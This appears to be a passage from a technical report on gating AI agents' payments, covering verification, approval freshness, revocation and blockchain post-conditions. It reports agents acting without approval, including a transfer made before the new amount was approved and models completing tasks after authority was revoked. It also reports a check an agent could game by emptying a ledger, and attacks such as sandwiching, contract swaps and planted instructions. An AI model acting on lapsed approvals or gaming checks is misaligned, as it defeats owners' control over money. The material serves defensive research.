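### Checking a financial claim with FinVerify

Some facts behind a transaction are the results of an analysis, such as a company's debt or sales growth. Redoing the arithmetic may catch few of the errors in these results. In *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model classified 190 wrong answers by financial agents, and only two were accounting errors such as a wrong sum or sign. In 145, the evidence was missing or wrong, or did not support the answer. Another 32 used a wrong definition, formula or interpretation.

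FinVerify turns a claim into checks in four steps.

1. A language model extracts the requested figure and the numbers behind it, with a verbatim quotation for each number.
2. A program discards any quotation that does not appear in the evidence or does not contain the number.
3. Fixed rules select the checks that apply. These cover whether the information was available at the time, whether the sources support the numbers, whether periods and units match, whether the accounts add up, and whether the formula is the right one.
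4. Programs run the checks and combine the results. For some formulas they use Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of equations and conditions can all be true together.

In one case, an agent stated that Texas Instruments had current assets of $8,946 million. The sum it used was correct:

3,225 + 1,656 + 1,963 + 2,102 = 8,946

But the company's filing defines the total as the sum of five items, and the agent had left out one of them, inventory of 4,804. The true total was 13,750. Z3 found that the filed values, the formula and the stated answer could not all be true, so FinVerify rejected the claim.

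Guan and colleagues compared FinVerify with a language model acting as a judge. Precision is the share of accepted answers that were correct.

| Test set | Answers | Precision, judge | Precision, FinVerify | Correct answers rejected, judge | Correct answers rejected, FinVerify | FinVerify undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step agent answers | 357 | 56.4% | 76.7% | 12 | 65 | 67 |
| XBRL company filings | 600 | 98.4% | 99.8% | 247 | 17 | 4 |
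| FinanceBench-67 | 67 | 69.7% | 87.9% | 22 | 6 | 17 |
| FinQA | 600 | 85.2% | 89.0% | 333 | 46 | 83 |
| TAT-QA | 600 | 93.1% | 92.1% | 338 | 13 | 39 |

FinVerify reached a decision on 81.2% of the multi-step answers. It performed best on company filings in XBRL, a machine-readable format in which it could look up official values and formulas. It accepted one wrong answer in 596 decisions on these filings. Its precision was close to the judge's where it had only a passage and a table, as in FinQA and TAT-QA.

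The comparison somewhat favours FinVerify, because FinVerify could read company filings that the judge did not have, and because Guan and colleagues tested it on the same wrong multi-step answers they had used to derive its checks.

FinVerify checks claims but does not yet authorize actions. Guan and colleagues present it as an aid to human reviewers and leave the link between a verified claim and a proposed action to future work. Of the 90 multi-step answers it accepted, 21 were wrong, which is far too many for a system that decides whether to release money.

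### When the gate cannot decide

FinVerify accepts a claim only if every applicable check passes, and rejects it only if a check proves a violation. Otherwise, it abstains. With only two verdicts, it would have to treat missing evidence either as support or as proof of an error. If the supplier register is offline when the agent submits invoice 204, the gate has no evidence that the payment is wrong, but it can't accept the account number either.

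Bhardwaj and colleagues also use three verdicts, in a system that checks whether an agent has finished its work. Their third verdict, incapacity, is much narrower than abstention. A checker may return it only if someone called the checker incorrectly or if one of the checker's own files is missing or unreadable. Empty or garbled work from the agent never counts as incapacity, because the agent can fix its work if the checker explains the problem, but it can't repair the checker's reference data.

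A payment gate needs both distinctions. If the agent proposes invoice 204 without having looked up the supplier, FinVerify's approach would be to abstain, while Bhardwaj and colleagues would have the gate reject the submission and tell the agent what is missing. TraceGrant's "proof gap" has the same practical effect. If the register is offline, the gate should hold the payment and alert whoever maintains the register, because another attempt by the agent would be pointless and might lead it to look for the account number in its emails. If the register and the invoice give different account numbers, the owner should call the supplier on a phone number from the firm's own records.

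None of these cases justifies paying. A late payment may cost the firm a fee, but money sent to a thief may never be recovered. Ameur and colleagues compared three ways to handle calls whose destinations IntentFlow could not resolve, using 30 legitimate tasks and 30 attacks on database queries. Blocking the calls stopped every attack but completed only 14 of the legitimate tasks. Letting them through completed no more legitimate tasks and allowed five attacks. Asking the user completed 28 and allowed no attacks, assuming the user always answered correctly.

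The gate must also detect when a check had nothing to examine. Bhardwaj and colleagues found a bookkeeping check that required debits to equal credits and every transaction to have a category. An empty ledger satisfies both conditions, so an agent could pass by deleting every transaction. Similarly, the condition "every warning about the payee's name has been resolved" is true if nobody ran the name check, so the gate must first require a result from that check.

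The firm's statistics should also include undecided cases. Before Bhardwaj and colleagues settled on their narrow definition, 24 of their checkers reported incapacity when the agent's work was empty or malformed. This removed 84 of 233 deliberately damaged test cases from the error rate and made it look perfect.

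## Verdict freshness: when an earlier approval no longer counts

The evidence for a payment can be complete when the gate checks it but out of date by the time the money leaves, for example if the supplier cancels invoice 204 in between. A verdict is fresh if the facts and permissions behind it still hold when the action takes effect, and stale otherwise.

### Age and freshness

A verdict is fresh as long as nothing it depends on has changed, even if it is a day old. If the owner revoked the grant five seconds ago, a verdict issued ten seconds ago is stale.

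*Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) measured how often verdicts change in five simulated control systems. For each action that a controller proposed, a fixed checker gave one verdict at the time and another based on the situation eight steps later. The verdict changed for 5.3% of actions in a system that assigns jobs to servers and for 48.4% in a network of small wireless devices. These rates are hard to compare because a step lasts longer in some systems than in others. In the wireless network, however, the rate was already near 48% after one step and hardly rose after that, so the age of a verdict there was a poor guide to whether it still held.

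A fixed time limit is therefore a crude remedy. When the researchers rejected every approval beyond a certain age, the network's average score fell from −960 to −1,200, because the rule also discarded approvals that were still good. They did better by estimating a lifetime for each approval:

lifetime = distance to the limit ÷ recent rate of change

Without a freshness check, 24% of the network's correct approvals had become wrong by the time they were used. With the estimated lifetimes, none had, and the score stayed at −960. At the firm, if a payment would leave €1,200 of the daily budget unspent and other agents are spending €400 a minute, the approval is good for about three minutes. The method suits quantities that change gradually, but it can't predict that a supplier will cancel an invoice, so the gate has to check the current record for such facts.

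Expiry dates still limit how long a forgotten permission can do harm. But *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a token may still be valid after its task ends, and that a call that was right as the first step of a task may be wrong as the fiftieth. Very short expiry dates also have a drawback, since owners who tire of repeated requests start choosing "remember my approval".

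A more direct method is to store, with each verdict, the version of everything it depends on. *Who Holds the Pen?* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents SpecHarness, a system built to decide when an agent has met its instructions. In SpecHarness, a result is fresh if all the stored versions match the current ones, stale if one is known to differ, and unknown if some version is missing. A payment gate should treat an unknown result like any other case it cannot decide, and hold the payment.

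### What can change after an approval

Four kinds of change can make a verdict on invoice 204 stale:

- The grant changes. The owner revokes it, or it expires.
- The facts change. The supplier cancels the invoice or issues a new version.
- The policy changes. The owner lowers the limit per payment from €5,000 to €3,000.
- A prerequisite fails. The warehouse withdraws its confirmation that the goods arrived.

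Any of these can happen while everything else stays the same. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), a user approves an invoice payment, and the firm then blocks the vendor. The approval must no longer count, even though nobody has revoked it.

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) produced a failure of this kind in a live run of a coding agent (*Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*). One session queued a change to a file and waited for approval. Meanwhile, a second session got its own approval and changed the same file. When the first change ran, it overwrote the newer version. The program that ran it had checked the user, the file's location, the operation and the version of the permissions, but not whether the file was still the version the approval referred to. After the researchers tied each approval to a revision of the file, the program blocked all 160 conflicting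 overwrites in a controlled test, none of which a check for revoked approvals would have blocked.

### Approvals that never covered the action

An approval that is still fresh can also fail to authorize an action if it was given for a different one. *Bank-World* (2026), a collection of simulated banking tasks, includes a run in which a Gemini agent had approval to transfer $43,650. It then found evidence that the right amount was $51,800, requested a new approval, and transferred the larger amount without waiting for the answer. The manager approved the new amount three minutes later, but the run scored zero because the agent's only approval at the time of the transfer was for $43,650.

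In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) examined 17 security advisories for repaired flaws in the agent products OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the approval had never covered what the product executed. Cursor's installation dialog, for instance, showed users a command but not its arguments. In OpenClaw, permission to run one exact command also let the same program run with other arguments.

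In the other five, something changed between approval and execution. OpenClaw would run a script the user had approved even if someone had since rewritten it. It could also execute a queued action after the operator had tightened the policy. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they don't establish which kind of failure is more common. But both kinds occur in real products, and they need different remedies. Rechecking an approval just before execution doesn't help if the approval is too vague to compare with the action.

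Programmers call the gap between a check and the action that relies on it a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, or TOCTOU. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, were the first to study it in language-model agents. They took 66 tasks with at least two tool calls from AgentDojo and judged by hand that 56 could contain such a gap. An agent might read a calendar and later act as though it hadn't changed. They combined three defences: rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans, watching for risky pairs of tool calls, and fusing such pairs into a single tool. The combination reduced the share of executed runs with a vulnerability from 12% to 8% and shortened the gap between the two calls from 1.77 seconds to 0.08.

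A gap that short is much harder to exploit, but the defence only shortens the time between tool calls. It does not protect a payment that waits overnight for the owner's approval. The problem is also widespread in agents that operate a web browser. A survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), mentions follow-up work that found it in ten open-source browser agents. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) explains that a web page can change while the agent plans its next click, so the click may land on something else.

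### What must hold when the payment goes out

Santos-Grueiro proposes a rule called commit-time authorization. At the moment an action takes effect, at least one complete and current justification must cover that exact action. A justification J combines an approval with the evidence it depends on, and it is valid only if eight conditions hold together:

Valid(J) = Shape ∧ Trusted ∧ Coherent ∧ Live ∧ Current ∧ Ready ∧ Bound ∧ Eligible

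| Condition | For invoice 204, at the moment of payment |
|---|---|
| Shape | Every required piece of evidence is there exactly once |
| Trusted | Each piece has a valid signature from the service entitled to issue it |
| Coherent | All the pieces belong to the same justification |
| Live | The approval is still in force and names this exact payment |
| Current | The invoice is still the version that the owner approved |
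| Ready | The warehouse has confirmed the delivery |
| Bound | The outgoing order has the approved payee, amount and reference |
| Eligible | Nobody has cancelled the task that is making the payment |

The payment may run if

there is a J among the available justifications with Valid(J)

If one approval has lapsed but another still covers the payment, the payment goes through. A standing grant can also satisfy the rule if the approval service uses it to derive an approval for each exact payment.

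The gate can check only the facts that its policy lists, so a payment to a blocked supplier can satisfy all eight conditions if the firm's policy does not require the supplier to be unblocked. If the policy lists too much, the gate can refuse valid actions. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, the evidence depended on a counter that advanced whenever anything in the service changed, and the gate refused all nine valid actions. When the evidence covered only the facts relevant to each action, the gate allowed all nine and still refused the six invalid ones. The approval for invoice 204 should therefore depend on that invoice and its supplier, not on unrelated edits to the accounts.

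### How two approvals can pass for one

A gate that checks the conditions one at a time can accept a payment that no approval covers. Suppose version 7 of invoice 204 charges €4,800 for twelve chairs, and the owner approves it (approval A). The supplier then issues version 8, with the same total and account number but only ten chairs. The owner approves version 8 (approval B), then notices the higher price per chair and revokes B, but nobody thinks to revoke A.

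The agent proposes the payment, and the gate asks three separate questions.

1. Is there a live approval for paying €4,800 to this account for invoice 204? Yes, approval A.
2. Is there approved evidence for the invoice's current version, which is 8? Yes, the record that came with approval B.
3. Does the outgoing order match the approved payee, amount and reference? Yes, these are the same in both versions.

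The gate accepts, even though no live approval covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro calls this evidence pooling. It requires no forgery, because both records are genuine and each is current in the respect the gate checks.

The "Coherent" condition prevents an agent from pooling evidence from different justifications. Every piece of evidence carries the identifier of the justification for which a service issued it, and the gate accepts only pieces with the same identifier. Approval A then fails because its version is out of date, and approval B because the owner revoked it. In a test with LangChain's approval software, the gate refused a pooled justification but executed the action when the identifier check was removed.

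Pooling has so far appeared only in examples Santos-Grueiro constructed, and none of the 17 advisories involves it. The remedy also depends on accurate records. If the approval service attached version 8 to approval A by mistake, the gate could not detect the error. The service must store the version the owner actually saw and never reuse an identifier.

### The last check and the payment must be one step

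Even a check of all eight conditions can be out of date by the time the order is sent. The gate might check at 10:10:00, the owner might revoke the approval at 10:10:01, and the order might go out at 10:10:02. A second check at 10:10:01 would shorten the gap but not eliminate it.

The final check therefore has to be atomic with the payment, like the budget check described earlier. The gate locks the approval and the invoice record, checks the conditions, releases the order if they are met, and only then unlocks the records. A revocation that takes effect before the lock makes the payment fail, but one that arrives during the lock has to wait and comes too late to stop the payment.

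Santos-Grueiro compared the options on three small services, each with four authorized and four unauthorized actions. Without a guard, all 12 unauthorized actions went through. A separate recheck just before the action still let nine through, including all three where authority was lost after the recheck. An atomic check let none through. Every option allowed all 12 authorized actions. The firm can lock only its own records, not those of a bank or a blockchain. The next section covers this limit.

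### When another service holds the approval

Approvals are often in one system and payments in another. The payment service cannot lock the approval service's database, so an approval can disappear after the payment service reads it but before the payment is made. In 300 test requests across two such services, reading both services again before acting stopped every action whose approval was already gone, but none whose approval disappeared after the second reading.

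One solution is for the approval service to hand over a small piece of authority in advance. This is a reservation of permission rather than of money, and it works as follows:

1. The approval service checks the justification for invoice 204.
2. It issues a signed reservation for that exact payment, with the invoice's version, an expiry time and a nonce.
3. The payment service checks the reservation and the current version of the invoice. In a single step, it marks the nonce as used and releases the order.

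If the reservation lasts for a time τ and each service's clock is within ε of the true time, the payment can happen at most

τ + 2ε

after the approval service issued the reservation. Each clock adds one ε. Take a reservation of 30 seconds and clocks that may be half a second off. At exactly 10:00:00, the approval service's clock runs half a second fast and shows 10:00:00.5, so it sets the expiry at 10:00:30.5. The payment service's clock runs half a second slow and reaches 10:00:30.5 when the true time is 10:00:31. The longest possible delay is 31 seconds.

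During that time, the reservation can remain valid after its approval has ended. If the owner revokes the approval at 10:00:05, the payment service receives no notice and may still pay until 10:00:31. It will detect a new version of the invoice, because it stores that record itself, but not a prerequisite that has failed since step 1. For revocation to take effect immediately, the payment service would have to check with the approval service just before paying, or both would have to commit together. A firm that uses reservations accepts a known delay instead.

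The delay can be short. Santos-Grueiro ran the two services on separate cloud machines, with sixteen programs making requests at once. About 97% of the reservations were used within 100 milliseconds, and all of them were used when the expiry was 300 milliseconds. Half a minute is far more than an automated payment needs. Compared with a direct authorization check, Santos-Grueiro's gate added an average of 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the first decision, and less than a millisecond to a complete process of about 50 milliseconds.

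### Whether agents notice that their authority has gone

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether models would stop on their own. Five models worked on 18 tasks in simulated services. Their instructions allowed a change only while its approval and the conditions behind that approval still held. Partway through, the services withdrew the approval or altered one of those conditions. Depending on the run, the agent received no signal, a notice of the change, or a tool for looking up the current status. The table shows how many runs without a gate ended with the agent completing the task through an unauthorized action.

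| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Claude Fable 5 has smaller totals because its provider's safety filter refused the remaining runs.

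A notice nearly eliminated the problem for the three strongest models. Timing partly explains 12 of Qwen's 15 failures after a notice, because it had sent the final call together with the preparation, before any notice could arrive. The status tool helped only models that used it. GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the status after the change in 34 of its 36 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 12.

Without a signal, the agents could not see some of the changes, so their failures in those cases were not mistakes of judgment. But they could have found 14 of the 36 changes with their ordinary reading tools. GPT-5.6 Sol still acted without authority in eight of those 14 cases, and Gemma in 13.

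A more careful model would not be enough. In LangChain, an agent proposes an action, the software waits for a person's approval, and then it executes the action without consulting the model again. In 23 runs across the five models, Santos-Grueiro changed the facts during the wait. LangChain executed all 28 pending actions. When the gate was in place, the gate refused all 28. Four of the models then read the current state before doing anything else, and made 19 authorized changes and no unauthorized ones.

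Common tests of agents can hide this failure. τ-bench, a widely used set of simulated customer-service tasks, checks only the final state of the database. Santos-Grueiro added a permission to three of its tasks and revoked it just before the agent's first change. Four of the models went ahead in all three of their runs, and Qwen did so in one. The scorer gave all 13 runs full credit. When a gate blocked these changes, the agents got no credit. A firm that chose its agent by such scores could favor one that acts on revoked approvals.

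### Rejecting stale work and running it again

An agent may spend an hour reconciling invoices before it proposes a payment, and much can change in that time. *Authority at Commit Time* (Salas, 2026) describes a system that lets agents prepare proposals using old information but never act on it. Each proposal lists the policies, facts and software components it depends on. A central service compares the list with the current state, runs its own check of the proposal, and returns one of five answers.

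| Answer | Reason | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Everything relevant is current, and the check passes | The service records the payment and queues the order |
| Reject as stale | Something that affects the task has changed | The agent loads the current state and does the work again |
| Reject on verification | The check fails | The agent corrects the proposal, or a person takes over |
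| Duplicate | The service has already decided on this payment | The agent gets the earlier answer |
| Unavailable | The service cannot decide | The agent waits |

The method comes from optimistic concurrency control, which Kung and Robinson described for databases in 1981. A transaction reads what it needs without locking anything, does its work, and checks at the end whether another transaction has changed what it read. If so, it starts over. This is efficient when conflicts are rare, because transactions don't have to wait for locks.

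Salas extends the list of things that must not have changed to include the versions of the policies, the model, the prompt, the tools and the checking program. If the firm replaces a model because it misreads amounts, the old model's pending proposals become stale, even if the invoices haven't changed.

Requiring fresh verdicts can waste work. If the owner changes the policy in the fifty-ninth minute of an hour-long task, the agent may have to repeat all of it. The service limits this waste by rejecting only the work that the change affects. When Salas replaced the tax standard halfway through a test approval of a new vendor, the system repeated the tax check but kept the finished check of the vendor's legal identity. Agents can also submit intermediate results to detect changes sooner. For payments, repeating work is usually worthwhile, since an hour of computation costs much less than a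 wrong transfer of €4,800. However, the service needs a record of what each task depends on. If a proposal leaves out a relevant policy, it can look current when it isn't.

An accepted payment stays accepted, even if the owner changes the policy a moment later. The remaining gap is the time the order spends in the queue, which the firm has to keep short.

In a test on one machine with recorded proposals, the service issued 18 commands and the outside system carried out exactly 18 actions. Salas then gave some of the agents their own credentials for the outside system, and the number of actions rose to 26. The service's records were internally complete and consistent, but they omitted the eight extra actions. A comparison with the outside system's log found all eight in 61 to 130 milliseconds, but only after they had happened. A firm can compare its gate's log with its bank statement in the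 same way. The comparison will find a payment that bypassed the gate, but the firm may not get the money back.

Some firms may want agents to keep paying while the central service is out of reach. They can let local gateways decide from stored copies of the rules, but safety then depends partly on the gateways' clocks and connections. Salas's gateways made no stale commits in 60 under normal conditions. In the stress tests, a gateway with a wrong clock acted 26 milliseconds before the change it relied on was due, and two versions of the rules were in force at once for about a third of a second. These are small intervals on a single machine, but a gateway that loses its connection for an afternoon could work from old rules for much longer unless its permission to decide expires. In the central design, a disconnected agent waits, and the supplier gets its money late. The firm will notice that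 delay, but it might never notice a payment made under a revoked grant.

### When a payment is due before anyone can check

*ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies payments that fall due before the payment service can find out which of several approved plans is current. A signature doesn't show that a plan is current, because the owner may have signed a newer one since. Ordinary payments have the same weakness. The New York State Comptroller found that the City University of New York had paid $544 twice because the recipient cashed the original check before the university stopped it.

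Zheng and colleagues calculated how much a compromised agent could misdirect in such a case. Say the firm owes four suppliers €1,200, €400, €400 and €400. The owner approves the usual account and one alternative account for each supplier, on condition that at most one supplier switches. The €1,200 supplier then switches to its alternative account, but the payment service can't confirm this in time.

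A cap on the total paid to alternative accounts must be at least €1,200, or the service could not pay that supplier correctly. Under that cap, the agent can misdirect all €2,400 by paying €1,200 to the old account and €400 to each of the three wrong alternatives. If the service instead allows only one payment to an alternative account, the agent can misdirect at most €1,600, by paying €1,200 to the old account and €400 to one wrong alternative.

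No rule can reduce the loss further without new information. The same four payments would be correct if the second supplier had been the one to switch, and the service cannot tell the two situations apart. In larger simulated batches, with a quarter of the payments open to change, counting payments reduced the worst possible loss by 10% to 17% compared with a cap on the amount. In the original payment scenarios, the reduction was only 2.7%. The firm gains much more by holding every payment that can wait for confirmation, which removes the risk for those payments.

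### Revoking authority that an agent has passed on

Revocation becomes harder once an agent has delegated work. Suppose the owner revokes the invoice agent's grant at noon, after the agent has started two helpers, scheduled a payment for three o'clock, and sent a request that is waiting at a payment provider. Even if the owner stops the agent's program and revokes its key, and the provider confirms that it has received a cancellation, the scheduled payment can still go out at three.

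No single step by the owner removes the old authority everywhere. Stopping a program does not stop helpers on other machines. Revoking one key leaves in place the keys that the agent derived from it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that revoking a key also does not cancel a request the agent has already submitted. When a provider confirms a cancellation, it may mean only that it will try to cancel the request.

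Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, set out what a complete revocation requires. It uses generation numbers and fences, like their protocol for budgets:

1. A central record retires the current generation of the grant. From then on, nobody can issue or extend a permission under it.
2. Every service that can release money installs a fence, after which it rejects any payment under the old generation.
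3. Each service accounts for the payments under the old generation that it accepted before its fence. If one went through at three seconds past noon, it appears in this account.
4. The system traces every message in which one service handed work to another. Each must have ended in acceptance by a known service, rejection at a fence, or expiry.

The third and fourth steps are needed because a request can still be travelling between two services when every service correctly reports that it has nothing left to do.

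The result is "quiescent" if no payment can happen under the grant any more, "not quiescent" if the system has found work that is still live, and "indeterminate" if evidence is missing. Waiting does not resolve an indeterminate result. The revocation therefore cannot be confirmed if a service can neither install a fence nor report what it has accepted, unless the old permission expires and the service enforces the expiry.

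A helper may also work under a second grant, for example from the firm's subsidiary. Stopping it would interrupt legitimate payments, but letting it continue unchanged would leave it using the revoked grant. Zhu and Wang allow it to continue only if the second grant is sufficient by itself and the system moves each remaining task to that grant in a single recorded step.

The protocol was tested on 17 cases with simulated services on one machine, and all 17 ended as predicted. In the two cases with only a confirmed cancellation, an already scheduled action still went through. It also went through when the generation had been retired but no fence installed. When the generation had been retired and a fence installed, the service rejected the action, even after a restart and even when the request came from a program with an outdated copy of the records. The protocol has not been tested with real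 providers, many of which may lack the functions it needs. Before a firm connects its agent to a payment service, it should therefore find out whether the service can refuse old permissions on demand and list the payments it has already accepted.

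## Transactions that settle after the last check

A gate can't lock a blockchain while it checks and releases a payment. A signed transaction joins a public queue, and the network executes it later. Meanwhile, other people can change the prices and contracts that the gate relied on. *Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) uses the term "state drift" for a change between the state the gate checked and the state in which the transaction runs.

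Suppose the firm keeps some money in a crypto wallet, and its agent submits a swap of 10,000 USDC, a token worth about a dollar, for WETH, a token that represents ether. The agent uses a pool, a contract that holds both tokens and raises the price of the one people are buying. While the swap waits in a public queue, anyone who sees it can buy WETH first, let the agent buy at the higher price, and then sell. This is called a sandwich attack. The network's rules allow it, and *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) concludes that agents must treat the public queue as hostile.

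Attackers can also change a contract after a wallet simulates the transaction. ScamSniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* describes a phishing site that invited a user to claim some ether. The user's wallet simulated the transaction and correctly showed a tiny gain. The site then altered the contract. About 30 seconds later the user signed the transaction, which drained the wallet of 143.45 ether, worth about $461,000.

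### Why the usual checks miss it

A list of approved contracts identifies them by address, but the administrator of an upgradeable contract can replace its code without changing the address. The list also does not protect against sandwich attacks, which can happen in a legitimate pool.

A simulation runs the transaction on a private copy of the current state. ScamSniffer recommends repeating it just before critical steps, but the state can still change before the transaction settles. *OMNIINTENT* (2026) describes a checker that tries to forecast the next block, which is the group of transactions the network will execute next. It sorts the pending transactions by the fee they offer, fills a block with them, and runs the agent's transaction in many randomized versions of that block. If too few runs succeed, it warns the user. This can reveal problems caused by transactions that are already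 pending, but an attacker can still submit a new one after the forecast.

A language model that reviews the transaction has the same problem, because it gives its opinion before the change happens.

### How Proof-Gated Signing works

Traders already have a partial remedy, which is to set a minimum output. If a swap returns less than that amount, the network undoes it. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 21-day market in which 3,505 agents traded about $20 million with their users' real money. Software outside the model enforced minimum outputs and a maximum trade size. A misled agent can set the minimum to zero, so it matters who sets it. A minimum output also covers only one token in one swap, so it would not catch a hidden transfer in the same transaction.

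Ghosh's system, Proof-Gated Signing, extends the idea to the whole wallet and prevents the agent from choosing the limits. The gate holds the signing key and handles each proposed transaction in six steps.

1. The gate simulates the transaction on a copy of the current state.
2. It extracts the effects: the change in every priced token, the amounts that approved payees receive, the allowances (permissions for others to take tokens later) and the ownership of the firm's contracts. It refuses the transaction if the simulation fails or the effects break a fixed rule, for example by leaving an untrusted contract with an allowance.
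3. It asks a solver for a counterexample, meaning prices within an agreed band at which the simulated result would lose too much. If there is one, the gate refuses and gives it to the agent as the reason.
4. It derives post-conditions on the transaction's result. The wallet may not pay out more than in the simulation, must receive at least 99% of what it received there, and may not lose any other tracked token. Approved payees must receive their money, allowances must stay within their simulated values, and ownership must not change.
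5. It asks the solver to prove that every result meeting the post-conditions satisfies the loss policy at every price in the band. If the proof fails, the gate removes the 1% tolerance and tries once more. If that fails too, it refuses.
6. It signs one transaction that contains both the agent's calls and the post-conditions. The wallet, which is itself a contract, runs the calls, checks the post-conditions and undoes everything if one of them fails.

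The blockchain executes all of step 6 as a single atomic transaction, so nobody can change anything between the calls and the check. The proof in step 5 covers every result that the wallet can accept, however the state has changed since the simulation. Any transaction that completes therefore satisfies the policy, which is Ghosh's main theorem.

The gate generates the proof for this obligation, so the agent doesn't have to find one. Ghosh acknowledges that this policy doesn't need a solver, since testing the extreme prices and results would be enough. The solver becomes useful when an owner adds rules that link several assets.

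### One swap in numbers

In Ghosh's tests, the policy had two limits:

loss ≤ 3% × value sent + $25

losses so far in the session + loss ≤ $5,000

The loss is the value that leaves the wallet minus the value that arrives. Payments to approved payees count as neither loss nor value sent. Each price may differ from its stated value by up to 0.5% in either direction.

Say the agent's swap of 10,000 USDC returns 3.99 WETH in the simulation, with WETH at $2,500. With the tolerance of 1%, the wallet must receive at least

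0.99 × 3.99 = 3.9501 WETH

The worst prices in the band are $1.005 for USDC and $2,487.50 for WETH. At these prices, the largest loss that the post-conditions allow is

10,000 × 1.005 − 3.9501 × 2,487.50 ≈ $224

and the policy permits

0.03 × 10,050 + 25 ≈ $326

The proof succeeds, because any larger amount of WETH only reduces the loss. The gate signs.

If a sandwich attack then cuts the return to 3.8 WETH, the wallet undoes the swap. The firm keeps its 10,000 USDC and pays only the network fee. A return of 3.92 WETH would also fail, even though the worst-case loss of about $299 is within the policy, because the wallet checks the post-conditions, not the policy. An attacker who reads the post-conditions could aim for a return just above 3.9501 WETH and cost the firm about $100, so the tolerance affects security as well as convenience.

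### Results on 260 scenarios

Ghosh tested the system on 260 scripted scenarios, 140 harmful and 120 harmless. A scenario counted as harmful if, without any defence, attackers gained money or control of the firm's vault, or money was destroyed. This definition does not depend on the policy. The simulation-only gate in the table checks the same policy but attaches no post-conditions.

| Defence | Harmful scenarios prevented | Harmless scenarios passed | Total lost to attackers or destroyed |
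|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 140 | 120 of 120 | $12.18 million |
| Simulation only | 81 (57.9%) | 117 (97.5%) | $855,000 |
| Allowlist | 100 (71.4%) | 100 (83.3%) | $558,000 |
| Proof-Gated Signing | 131 (93.6%) | 117 (97.5%) | $42,000 |

In 50 of the harmful scenarios, an attacker changed the state after the check. Simulation alone missed all 50. The allowlist missed 40 and stopped the other ten only because the upgradeable pool they used was not on the list. With Proof-Gated Signing, attackers gained nothing in all 50 scenarios. The wallet undid 40 transactions. In the remaining ten, the attacker read the post-conditions and found no profitable sandwich attack that satisfied them, so the swaps went through normally. Without a guard, the same attacker took between $13,300 and $32,300 per scenario.

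Ghosh designed both the system and the scenarios, so the percentages don't show how well it would protect against real attackers. The scenarios used simplified contracts, and nobody has measured how often real transactions drift in this way. The sandwich result also depends on the pool's size and its 0.3% fee, which the attacker had to pay twice.

The extra checks added a median of about 41,000 gas, the unit in which Ethereum measures computation. With ether at $2,500, that costs about $0.10 at a gas price of 1 gwei and about $3 at 30 gwei. The median check took 0.16 seconds. An attacker can still make transactions fail, in which case the firm loses fees and time.

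The three harmless transactions that the gate blocked were swaps of roughly $100,000 to $117,000 that cost 2.2% to 2.6%. Those costs are below the 3% limit, but allowing for errors in both prices lowers the effective limit to about 2%. An owner has to choose these settings to suit the market. Barton and colleagues' agents paid fees of 2.3% on every swap, and at that rate Ghosh's settings would block any swap above about $9,000.

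### A model as reviewer

Ghosh also had Claude Opus 5.5 review 120 of the scenarios, given the user's task and a readable version of each call. It prevented 58.3% of the attacks, compared with 93.3% for Proof-Gated Signing on the same scenarios.

The model rejected all five swaps that were open to a sandwich attack, because the agent had set the minimum output to zero. But it allowed all five deposits into a fake bridge, a contract falsely presented as a way to move money to another blockchain, because the calls looked exactly like legitimate ones.

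When the model was also given simulation results, it still prevented 58.3% of the attacks. It now caught every fake pool, but it approved all five attacks through the upgradeable pool, up from two without the simulation. The simulation had run before the attacker replaced the pool's code, so it showed no problem, which apparently led the model to approve the transactions. Five cases are too few to measure this effect, and Ghosh tested only Claude models. An owner who approves transactions from a wallet preview could easily make the same mistake.

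The two methods work well together because a model can flag a risky plan before it does any harm, and post-conditions limit the damage if the model misses something. In 20 further runs with Claude models operating the wallet, most planted instructions failed because the agents ignored or declined them. But both models proposed the deposit into the fake bridge, and the gate blocked it.

### The flaw in crediting payments

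An independent audit of Ghosh's first version found a way to steal from payments. Money sent to an approved payee does not count as a loss, so the gate must calculate how much of each transfer to credit as payment. The first version credited the amount the agent intended to send. But some tokens deduct a fee from every transfer and send it to whoever controls the token.

Suppose the firm pays invoice 204 with 4,800 units of such a token. The fee is zero during the simulation, but the token's owner raises it to 30% before the payment runs. The wallet still sends exactly 4,800 units, so a condition on its own balance cannot detect that the supplier receives only 3,360.

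The repaired version credits no more than the payee received in the simulation, and the wallet checks that the payee actually gets that amount. When Ghosh turned off the check on what the payee receives, all ten attacks of this kind succeeded, and the attacker collected 30% to 90% of each payment.

### Many small losses, each within policy

All nine attacks that Proof-Gated Signing failed to prevent were slow drains. The attacker ran a pool that paid 98.5% of a fair price, and the misled agent traded there 20 to 30 times. Each swap lost about 1.8%, which the policy allowed. A stricter limit on single swaps would also block honest swaps, since some of those in the test lost up to 1.9%.

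Only the $5,000 session budget stopped these drains. The attacker gained between $4,530 and $4,760 in each of the nine cases, compared with $5,700 to $10,800 without a guard. In a tenth case, the first swap exceeded the per-transaction limit.

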